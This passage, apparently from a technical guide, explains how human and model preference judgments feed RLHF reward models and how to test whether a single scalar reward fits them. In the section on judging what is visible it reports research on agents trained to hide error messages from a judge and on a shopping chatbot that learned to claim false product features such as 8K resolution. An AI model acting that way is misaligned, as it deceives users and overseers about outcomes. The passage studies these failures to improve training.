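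Vague instructions also cause annotators to disagree. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could take this to mean applying company policy, community standards or a personal view. People may also answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training a system, sometimes going against their own view to teach it a norm. Instructions also change during a project. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract in which the first weeks go to calibration and buyers expect to discard more of the early data. A developer who keeps all of it combines judgments made under slightly different instructions.

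An outside judge may also miss what the user cares about. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. A language model judge that saw the same memories matched their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it picked the personalised answer substantially more often than they did.

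Some large datasets contain no side-by-side judgments. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) draws on SHP-2, whose builders inferred preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A later comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one, since it had less time to collect votes. Correcting for time is sensible, but the voters may never have compared the two comments. The label therefore has no obvious connection to how often a person would choose one over the other.

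### Which responses to pair

Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison with choice probability $p$ provides Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the reward gap, and the inverse of this information gives the variance of an efficient estimate. The information is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so a developer needs about 25 times as many judgments to measure the larger gap equally well. Close pairs are more informative, but a slight bias toward bullet points can also determine which response in a close pair gets the higher reward.

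Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. Developers also build pairs automatically. For example, they can ask a model for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that constraint, and label the first poem as the better answer to the constrained prompt. This label comes from a rule rather than a person's choice, so the size of the reward gap that the reward model learns between the two poems depends on the training procedure, not on how often people prefer one to the other.

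Selecting pairs for large differences also makes the results harder to generalise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to pick 15 of each participant's 100 candidate pairs, favouring those in which memory had changed the answer most. Under the paper's ordinary prompt, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%; the rest were ties. These rates describe the selected pairs and could differ for ordinary queries, where memory changes the answer less.

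### Ties and degrees of preference

A five-point scale has a middle option for ties, while the eight-point scale Anthropic used has none. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer $a$, 20 prefer $b$ and 20 see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, $a$ wins 75% of the remaining choices and the reward gap is 1.10. If everyone has to choose and the undecided pick at random, $a$ wins 70% and the reward gap is 0.85.

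Annotators also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In the aesthetic comparisons of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual tie rates ran from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of them probably use the middle option to mean "I can't tell", so their ties are weak evidence that the two items are equally good. Annotators differed even more in their ratings, where the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ran from 10% to 81%.

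Ratings of how much better one response is may carry information about the size of the reward gap. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". If a person chooses $a$ with probability $p$ on each occasion, independently, the two choices match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If all pairs in a group are treated as equally hard, these match rates imply reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. The two groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, though, so the difference could easily be chance.

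The researchers then kept only the "much better" judgments, 291 pairs, to train and test their reward model. This removes noise, but it also removes many of the close pairs from which a model could learn what a small gap looks like. (Developers can instead train on ties and graded labels directly, which is a matter for the fitting stage.)

### What an agreement rate can reveal

Researchers usually check labels by measuring how often annotators agree, but published agreement rates measure different things. The most recent, 68.0% overall in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, is how often people agreed with themselves. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 judgments about whether pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so chance agreement was also 99.5% and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero.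 When annotators choose between two responses in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so a raw rate of 70% corresponds to a kappa of 0.4.

*TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 preference judgments, above the 60–75% range it uses for comparison. Language models' judgments matched one another more than 90% of the time. This makes the models more consistent annotators, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

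Now suppose that annotators agree with each other 70% of the time on some pair. Two very different situations would produce that rate:

| | Everyone is unsure | Two settled camps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for $a$ | 82% | 82% |
| Two different people agree | 70% | 70% |
| A person repeats their own earlier choice | 70% | 100% |

In the first column, every annotator picks $a$ with probability 0.82 each time. In the second, 82% of annotators always pick $a$ and 18% always pick $b$. A developer who collects one label per pair sees $a$ with probability 0.82 either way. Asking a thousand people once each doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the number of votes for $a$ has the same distribution in both.

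Repeats by the same person do help. Let $m$ be the average probability of choosing $a$ across people and $v$ its variance. Two different people agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. One person's two choices match, on average, with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2 + 2v$. Half the difference between the two rates therefore measures stable disagreement. A hundred repeated comparisons would be enough to distinguish 70% from 100%, at a trivial cost next to a full dataset. (Annotator identities can also expose the camps, if the same people side together on many pairs.)

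More careful judging would settle the first case, probably in favour of $a$, but it would change nothing in the second, where a policy that always writes $a$ disappoints 18% of people.

The 68% self-agreement lies within the range that *TaP* cites, which hints that much of the disagreement in real data might be noise. But the tasks are different, and $v$ is unknown in the memory study because each participant judged only their own queries.

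Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, look for noise in individual people's ratings in two datasets. They note that widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. PRISM does contain repeats, and in 136 of 683 cases, the same annotator's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, a response with no opinion behind it. Ratings also shift when a person's use of the scale drifts, so these figures may overstate the noise in comparisons.

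Random answers would only shrink the estimated gaps, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency also biases the results. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also warn that two annotators can pass every repeat test while judging different things, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

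High agreement among annotators isn't always the right target. Coyne argues that checking for agreement makes sense when annotators stand in for the developers or report on facts. If they are meant to represent a divided public, selecting for agreement discards the differences of opinion the developer wanted to learn about.

### Judging the decisions instead of the reward

Even a perfectly consistent judge may compare clips of behaviour by something other than the reward the developer has in mind. Developers usually assume that people compare the sum of the true rewards at each step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, or how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available.

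Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that optimal behaviour would collect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, a clip that starts in $s_0$, collects total reward $R$ and ends in $s_T$ has

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big[R + V^*(s_T)\big].$$

The choice probability is then $\sigma(\text{regret}_b - \text{regret}_a)$ instead of $\sigma(R_a - R_b)$.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip, which seems much more likely. A developer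 who assumes those choices reflect summed reward will conclude that steps towards the goal earn more than steps away, although the true reward is −1 for each. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar example to examine the consequences of this mistake.

Another example from Knox and colleagues shows that summed reward can even rank two clips in the wrong order. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the damage happens after the clip ends.

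Knox and colleagues collected choices from people in a grid-world driving task. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to better policies. However, the regret model assumes that judges can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful where they lack expertise. If two clips start in the same state and run to the end, and actions have predictable results, the $V^*$ terms cancel and both models give the same probabilities. The choice of model therefore makes no difference when comparing two complete chat answers to one prompt, but these conditions don't hold for two half-finished attempts by an agent at a long task.

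### Judging what is visible

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that carries out tasks in a user's terminal while the judge sees only a log of the output. The judge has to guess from the log what happened, so her choices depend on the reward she expects.

Suppose a success is worth 1 to the user and a failure −1. A trusting judge believes an empty log means success 80% of the time, so she values it at 0.6. An agent that fails earns −1 if it shows the error message and 0.6 if it hides it, so training will favour hiding. The paper calls this deceptive inflation.

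Suspicion causes a different problem. If the judge believes that an empty log means success only 40% of the time, she values it at −0.2. A long log that proves success earns 0.7, after subtracting 0.3 for the nuisance of reading it. The agent therefore learns to print long logs, although the user would have preferred a success with an empty log, which is worth 1. The paper's term for this is overjustification. In both cases the labels accurately reflect the judge's beliefs, so collecting more of them would only give a more precise estimate of how good the agent's behavior looks to her.

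### Judging a prediction

Advice creates a similar problem even when the judge has read every word, because its value depends on what happens afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot has access to product features that the customer can't see. Buying nothing gives the customer a utility of 0, buying a product that fails the stated requirement gives −1, and buying a suitable product gives the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

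The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task by having a language model play the customer and choose the better of two interactions. When this model judged right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. In the alternative method, hindsight simulation, a model first simulates the outcome of the purchase, and the judge sees that outcome before giving feedback.

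The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. Those who had bought the product could then return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
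| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

(Regret has its everyday meaning here, unlike in the driving example.) The ratings before the outcome are almost identical, so immediate feedback from these people would have given the two chatbots nearly the same reward, even though one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The training labels came from a simulated customer, so the study doesn't show how quickly feedback from real customers would cause the same harm. But it does show that real people didn't notice the difference before the outcome.

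### How much better design can repair

One could reply that developers can fix these problems by changing the questionnaire. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by trying to make people's choices fit whichever preference model the learning algorithm assumed, regret or summed reward, without changing what the people wanted. When they showed people the computed regret or summed reward of each clip, choices followed the intended model closely. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could compute those numbers would already know the reward. Training people to apply one of the models also worked well, and developers could do that in practice. Rewording the question alone was less reliable, with significant effects only for some models in some settings.

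In a follow-up, however, people trained on one task and then given a new one no longer followed either model, perhaps because the procedure had tired them out. A company whose annotators switch to a different kind of task every hour should expect the same difficulty.

The obvious remedy for partial observation is to show judges the agent's actual commands as well as the log, but this works only if the judges have the time and skill to read the commands.

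Hindsight has the strongest evidence of the three, since it raised true utility among real participants while barely lowering immediate satisfaction. It also doesn't require a perfect simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that if the simulator never sees the chatbot's answer, training doesn't reward the chatbot for trying to distort the simulated outcome. But a simulator that consistently overrates some kind of product would still reward the chatbot for recommending it. Their shopping task also had an outcome that anyone could check within minutes. For medical or career advice, the outcome may take years to appear, and the learned reward can then be only as good as the simulator's forecasts.

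## Testing whether one scalar fits the comparisons

A scalar reward makes predictions about how the choices among three responses fit together. Testing them requires closed triples, meaning sets of three responses to the same prompt for which annotators have judged all three pairs. A developer can proceed in five steps:

1. Sample about five responses to each of several prompts, and have people judge all ten pairs many times, with the two responses in random order.
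2. Count how often three judgments on a triple form a cycle.
3. Fit a Bradley-Terry model, simulate judgments from it under the same design, and compare the two cycle rates.
4. Estimate the choice probabilities and test strong stochastic transitivity.
5. Hold out some pairs, fit rewards to the rest, and check the predictions for the held-out pairs.

Five responses form ten pairs and ten closed triples. At 20 judgments per pair, one prompt requires 200 judgments and 50 prompts require 10,000, so this test suits a sample of prompts. Psychologists already collect repeated choices in this way. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, each person chose between every two of five items up to 15 times. As the title indicates, choices can be inconsistent without being intransitive.

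### Why most preference datasets can't be tested

In a typical preference dataset, someone compares two responses to each prompt only once. Any reward function that scores the preferred response higher agrees with that judgment, and the dataset has no other judgments of the same responses that could contradict it. Even a million such pairs contain no closed triples, which are sets of three responses to the same prompt where every pair has been compared.

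Even when each item is compared several times, the items it is compared with may rarely be compared with each other. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) draws on a dataset of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appears in 14 different pairs, with five annotators per pair. If the pairing was random, the chance that two given opponents of a joke were also paired with each other is only about 0.3%.

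Some labels are transitive by construction. If an annotator ranks four responses and the developer splits the ranking into six pairs, those pairs cannot form a cycle. The preferences that Jahan and colleagues took from SHP-2 can't form one either, because they follow the order of the responses' vote scores, so they would pass a test for cycles whatever the voters thought.

### How many cycles to expect

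Three judgments on a triple have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles. People who flip coins therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples. People who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly also produce them. With reward gaps of 1, 1 and 2, the choice probabilities are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, and the two cycles have a total probability of

$$0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.119 \;+\; 0.269 \times 0.269 \times 0.881 \;=\; 0.064 + 0.064 \;\approx\; 0.127.$$

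The expected rate depends heavily on how far apart the responses are:

| Reward gaps | Cycles expected under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 25% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 20.8% |
| 1, 1, 2 | 12.7% |
| 2, 2, 4 | 2.8% |
| 3, 3, 6 | 0.4% |

A raw cycle rate therefore can't show whether the scalar assumption holds. A developer could lower it from 20% to 3% by choosing responses that differ more in quality, without making the assumption any truer. The rate also depends on the number of judgments per pair. If five people judge each pair and the majority decides, the 12.7% falls to 2.6%, while coin flips still give 25%. The simulation in step 3 has to use the same number of judgments per pair as the real data.

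It also has to copy which person made which comparisons. The figures above assume independent judgments, and Cattelan notes that judgments are independent when a different person makes each comparison but probably not when one person makes several. Someone who forms a single impression of each response and sticks to it will never produce a cycle, however inaccurate those impressions are.

The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley-Terry, the product rule makes the two terms in the sum above equal, so the cycles on any triple should run equally often each way. The earlier example had two equally good essays and a copy of the first with a typo. If different readers judge each pair, 24% of triples form the cycle in which the second essay beats the first, the first beats its copy, and the copy beats the second. Only 0.8% form the reverse cycle. This split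 of 31 to 1 rules out Bradley-Terry, even though the total is close to the rate that coin flips would produce. A developer can run this check with one judgment per pair by collecting many triples of the same kind, such as an original, an edited copy and an unrelated answer.

### Cycle rates of model judges

Many developers now use language models as annotators, so cycle rates for these models matter in practice, but these rates don't measure how often people's choices form cycles.

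Jahan and colleagues tested three models as judges of long answers to questions, asking each model three times per pair and taking the majority. GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2%, and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. The paper reports no such rate for people, and most of its human labels come from SHP-2, where cycles are impossible.

The paper also doesn't compare these rates with a null model, and the right null depends on which triples were counted. It treats a triple as untestable if the answer that appears in both of the first two comparisons wins both, because the last comparison then can't complete a cycle. If such triples were excluded, a judge that chose by coin flip would produce cycles in 33% of the remaining triples instead of 25%, since two of the six remaining outcomes are cycles. All three judges are well below either figure. But Gemini-2.5's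 rate may be higher than GPT-4o's because it is less coherent or because it sees smaller differences between the answers, and the rates can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

Jee and Shaw (2026) did use a proper null in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models which of two films they preferred, collecting 20,000 choices per model among 200 films. Cycles made up 3.8% to 12.7% of closed triples, depending on the model, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in choices simulated from each model's fitted Bradley-Terry scores.

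Jee and Shaw conclude that the choices are more coherent than Bradley-Terry assumes and that the model is therefore a conservative approximation. That is reasonable if the aim is a ranking. But too few cycles is also a misfit, because Bradley-Terry predicts a particular amount of inconsistency. The researchers had set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, and on repeated questions the models gave their usual answer at least 95.9% of the time. Their departures from the fitted ranking were mostly stable opinions about particular pairs, which Bradley-Terry can only treat as random slips. (Repeating a question at temperature 0 therefore does not measure a choice probability.)

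### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 asked people to choose between gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only four percentage points in the chance of winning, so a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize. They would then choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the chance of winning differs by 17 points between A and E, so the same person may choose E over A. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person compares the most important attribute first and turns to the second only if the difference in the first is too small to notice. No utility function can reproduce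 these choices. A reader would follow the same rule if they picked the better-written answer when the difference in accuracy was small, but the more accurate answer when it was large.

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues replied that most such data don't require intransitive preferences. A person might rank the gambles consistently at every moment but change the ranking from one moment to the next. The earlier example of three equally common rankings showed that such a mixture can produce a majority cycle. It can also produce a weaker one. Take 15 judges, or one person on 15 occasions, with these rankings of three responses:

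| Ranking, best first | Judges |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 |
| b, c, a | 4 |
| c, a, b | 4 |
| c, b, a | 1 |
| a, c, b | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 |

Nine of the 15 judges prefer $a$ to $b$, nine prefer $b$ to $c$, and nine prefer $c$ to $a$. The majority preferences form a cycle with a choice probability of 0.6 at each step, even though each judge's own preferences are consistent.

Not every set of choice probabilities can arise this way. Whenever a ranking puts $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, it also puts $a$ above $c$. The first two must occur together with probability at least $p(a,b) + p(b,c) - 1$, so

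$$p(a,b) + p(b,c) - p(a,c) \le 1.$$

In the example, the sum is $0.6 + 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.8$, which is allowed because it does not exceed 1. A cycle with 0.7 at each step gives 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it. The highest probability that such a mixture can produce at every step of the cycle is 2/3. For up to five items, some mixture of rankings fits the probabilities exactly if every triple satisfies this inequality in every order.

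Later work on people mostly supports the reply. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, disputed a brain-imaging study that had used a purely descriptive index to label participants intransitive. They reclassified the participants with two models of transitive choice, the mixture of rankings and weak stochastic transitivity. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites Regenwetter's group for the finding that violations of transitivity are relatively rare in both human and animal data.

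The reply supports the rationality of the people who make the choices, but it doesn't show that a scalar reward fits their comparisons. The 15 judges satisfy the inequality, yet their majority preferences form a cycle, which no single reward per response can reproduce. The essay probabilities also satisfy it ($0.50 + 0.97 - 0.51 = 0.96$) but don't fit Bradley-Terry. A developer who defends a reward model by citing how few people have intransitive preferences is therefore relying on the wrong test.

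In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave gambles of this kind to 20 language models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so sampling noise can't explain the results, and averaged over the two presentation orders. Of 6,000 triples, 330 (5.5%) were cycles, and 222 of those ran in Tversky's direction. They report that violations were far more frequent than in people given the same gambles.

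Song and colleagues also found two pitfalls in testing model judges. Raising the temperature made the models more likely to pass the mixture test, probably because it pushed all the probabilities towards 0.5, and random choices also pass it. When models were shown their ten most recent choices, the average number of conditions in which they satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, so collecting each judgment in a fresh conversation is safer.

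### Finding no cycles is weak evidence

Cattelan's data on universities, used earlier to compare the logistic and normal curves, are one of the few public sets of human choices that cover all three pairs in every triple. About 300 students judged all 15 pairs of six universities. With ties split as before, the majorities rank them London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm, and none of the 20 triples contains a cycle.

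Strong stochastic transitivity nearly holds too. St. Gallen narrowly beats Barcelona, so it should beat Stockholm at least as often as Barcelona does, but St. Gallen beats Stockholm 59% of the time and Barcelona beats it 64% of the time. One other triple has a violation of about the same size. With 303 students, the standard error of each percentage is almost three points, so both violations could easily be due to chance.

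This still isn't strong evidence of transitivity. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests assume transitivity and look for violations, so a dataset can pass just because it is small. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and checks whether the data rule that out.

The test looks for the easiest way to turn some triple into a cycle. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $c$, each in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ judgments. Reversing the last result alone would create a cycle, and the evidence against that reversal is

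$$2n\big[\hat p \ln(2\hat p) + (1-\hat p)\ln(2(1-\hat p))\big].$$

This statistic must exceed 4.23 to pass the test at the 5% level. With 100 judgments per pair, a share of 60% gives 4.03, which fails, while 61% gives 4.88, which passes. At a share of 55%, passing requires about 420 judgments per pair. With more than three items, the result depends on the weakest triple.

The university comparisons fall far short of passing. St. Gallen beats Milan by only 154 to 149, which gives a value of about 0.08, even if we ignore that the same students judged every pair. Reversing that result would create a cycle, because St. Gallen beats Barcelona and Barcelona beats Milan. Near-ties like this are common among good responses, so a developer will rarely be able to confirm transitivity for a whole set of responses.

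Toyoda leaves open how to handle designs where some pairs have few or no judgments, and how to build a similar test for strong stochastic transitivity. Even passing that test would not establish that the Bradley-Terry model holds, since Shah and colleagues show that many tables meet the strong condition even though no Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model fits them well.

### Testing strong stochastic transitivity

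Chawla and colleagues measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity by their size. They order the items by Borda score, the share of its comparisons that an item wins, averaged over opponents. For every triple $i, j, k$ in that order, they compute

$$\max\big\{\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big\},$$

and average the results. If $i$ beats $j$ 70% of the time and $j$ beats $k$ 80% of the time, but $i$ beats $k$ only 65% of the time, the triple contributes 0.15.

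Noise alone makes this deficit positive. For three identical responses with 20 judgments per pair, taken in an order fixed in advance, the average deficit is about 0.09. So the researchers built a null model by fitting an increasing curve from differences in Borda score to choice probabilities. They simulated 1,000 datasets from it and checked how often the simulated deficit was at least as large as the observed one.

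The test covered seven open-weight language models and four tasks, with 50 items per task. The models chose which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

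In nearly all cases, the observed deficit was too large to be consistent with the null hypothesis. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, and the deficit exceeded the null every time. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. An excess of 0.0002 is too small to matter, regardless of its statistical significance.

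Fixing the order doesn't remove a bias towards whichever item appears first. Within each fixed-order group, the item earlier in the dataset's list is always shown first. Suppose jokes 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0, 2.5 and 1.5, and being shown first is worth 1 extra unit. Joke 2 then beats joke 3 88% of the time, joke 3 beats joke 1 62% of the time, and joke 2 beats joke 1 only 82% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though each joke has a single reward.

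Averaging over the two orders is a better control. If the bias is the same for every pair, the averaged probability is still an increasing function of the reward gap, so a link function exists. The study's pooled data average over orders, but they also mix four wordings, and a model may rank items differently under each one. The cleanest test would keep the wording fixed and average over the orders.

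The null is also approximate, because the justification for replacing rewards with Borda scores depends on the rewards being close together, which is doubtful for cities that a model can rank with near certainty. The researchers conclude that no single ordering with independent, identical noise can explain the violations. Their test therefore supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than this, though the larger deficits are hard to dismiss.

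The deficit can also miss real failures. The Borda order of the essays is first essay, second essay, copy. The first is preferred to the second with probability 0.50, the second to the copy with probability 0.51, and the first to the copy with probability 0.97. In this order, the deficit is zero. The violation appears only if the second essay is placed first, which the tie between the originals allows. The direction of the cycles reveals this misfit even when the deficit is zero, so it is worth computing both.

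### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, as Regenwetter's group proposed for people. For each choice, their model randomly draws one of up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores. The choice is then a coin flip with some probability, and otherwise follows those scores.

On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Extra rankings don't necessarily reflect different values, since they also appeared on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. The researchers call this structured confusion.

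Some of the results fit the mixture explanation poorly. The analysis found a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, yet both had clear excess deficits within fixed orders (0.033 and 0.077, respectively). A single Bradley-Terry ranking can't produce those deficits, even with coin flips added, so something else must cause them, possibly the position bias. DeepSeek's estimate of 4.9 rankings is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations with known answers the method became less accurate at five rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture from correlated noise.

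The study also includes human choices from the Moral Machine, though it reports no transitivity deficit for them. The mixture model split these choices into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tends to favor sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, tends to favor sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. The third, with 15%, has no clear interpretation. Because many different people made these choices, the rankings could reflect groups who disagree or individuals who switch between rankings. Only repeated judgments by the same people could distinguish the two. Training one reward on such a mixture disadvantages the people whose ranking loses out, as the next section discusses.

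### Predicting pairs that nobody showed the model

The last step is to test whether the scalar is good enough to use. The developer should hold out all judgments on each test pair, because a scalar reward is supposed to predict how two responses compare from how each fared against other responses. Holding out only some of a pair's judgments makes the test easier to pass, since the rest remain in the training data.

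Chawla and colleagues held out whole pairs in five rounds and compared the squared error of the choice probabilities predicted by the mixture and by a single set of scores. The mixture did as well or better in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. On jokes the gain was small or absent, although the analysis had found more than one ranking for five of the seven models. So finding more than one ranking doesn't guarantee better predictions, and a developer might reasonably keep the scalar in such a case.

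In the film study, fitted Bradley-Terry scores predicted between 68.9% and 83.0% of held-out choices. Jee and Shaw estimate that these accuracies are 82% to 90% of the best possible, given how consistently each model answers. Comparing accuracy with the best possible is good practice because 70% would be excellent on pairs that split judges 70 to 30, but poor on pairs where nearly all judges agree.

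But accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the preferred response higher. For the essays, even the true choice probabilities would predict only 66% of individual choices, and the fitted Bradley-Terry model also reaches 66% because it ranks every pair correctly. Yet all three of its choice probabilities are wrong, as shown earlier. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice actually made, reflects these errors. It is 0.59 for the fitted model and 0.51 for the true probabilities. That difference is acceptable to a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses, but it matters for training a policy against the scores, because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward gaps.

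## Pooling the choices of people who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many annotators, with no record of who made which choice. If the annotators want different things, fitting one reward per response settles their disagreement by some rule, even if the developer never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) derive this rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or mood, or the criterion in each dataset's instructions when a developer merges several datasets.

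One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are too wealthy to qualify and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 units on average. But 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher.

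The effect also appears in real data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

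| Training comparisons | Harmful response scores higher | Ranking accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model keeps most of the accuracy on helpfulness but is far worse at rejecting harmful responses than the model trained on harmlessness alone. Its input doesn't include the criterion an annotator used, though the model can sometimes infer it from the prompt.

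### How a strong minority preference disappears

Suppose 60% of people have a reward gap of +3 in favour of response A over response B, and 40% have a gap of −8. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A's share of the pooled choices is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-8) = 0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.0003 \approx 0.57.$$

A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts A ahead of B by $\ln(0.5717/0.4283) = 0.29$. The average reward gap is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 8 = -1.4$, so the fitted gap has the wrong sign for anyone who wants to maximize average reward. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the optimal policy for the fitted reward would produce A about 18 times as often as B.

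This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone with a gap of −3 already chooses B 95% of the time, so a stronger preference for B can raise that by at most five percentage points. In the table, only the minority's gap changes.

| Minority's gap | A's share of choices | Fitted gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67.9% | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| −3 | 59.1% | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| −8 | 57.2% | 0.29 | −1.4 |
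| −20 | 57.2% | 0.29 | −6.2 |

The average in the last column is valid only if a unit of reward represents the same utility for everyone, which we can't establish from the choices. If the choices of the 40% are four times as sensitive to utility differences as everyone else's, their gap of −8 corresponds to a utility difference of −2. The average is then +1, and the fitted model has the right sign.

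Flattening also has the benefit of limiting everyone's influence, which prevents catering to the people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such catering could be dangerous. For the Pell Grant, though, the extreme preference is the one that deserves attention.

### The fit ranks responses by Borda score

With more than two responses, the fit has to reconcile many choice probabilities at once. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, and let $w_{ab}$ be the number that $a$ wins. Maximum likelihood chooses the learned rewards $\hat r$ that maximize

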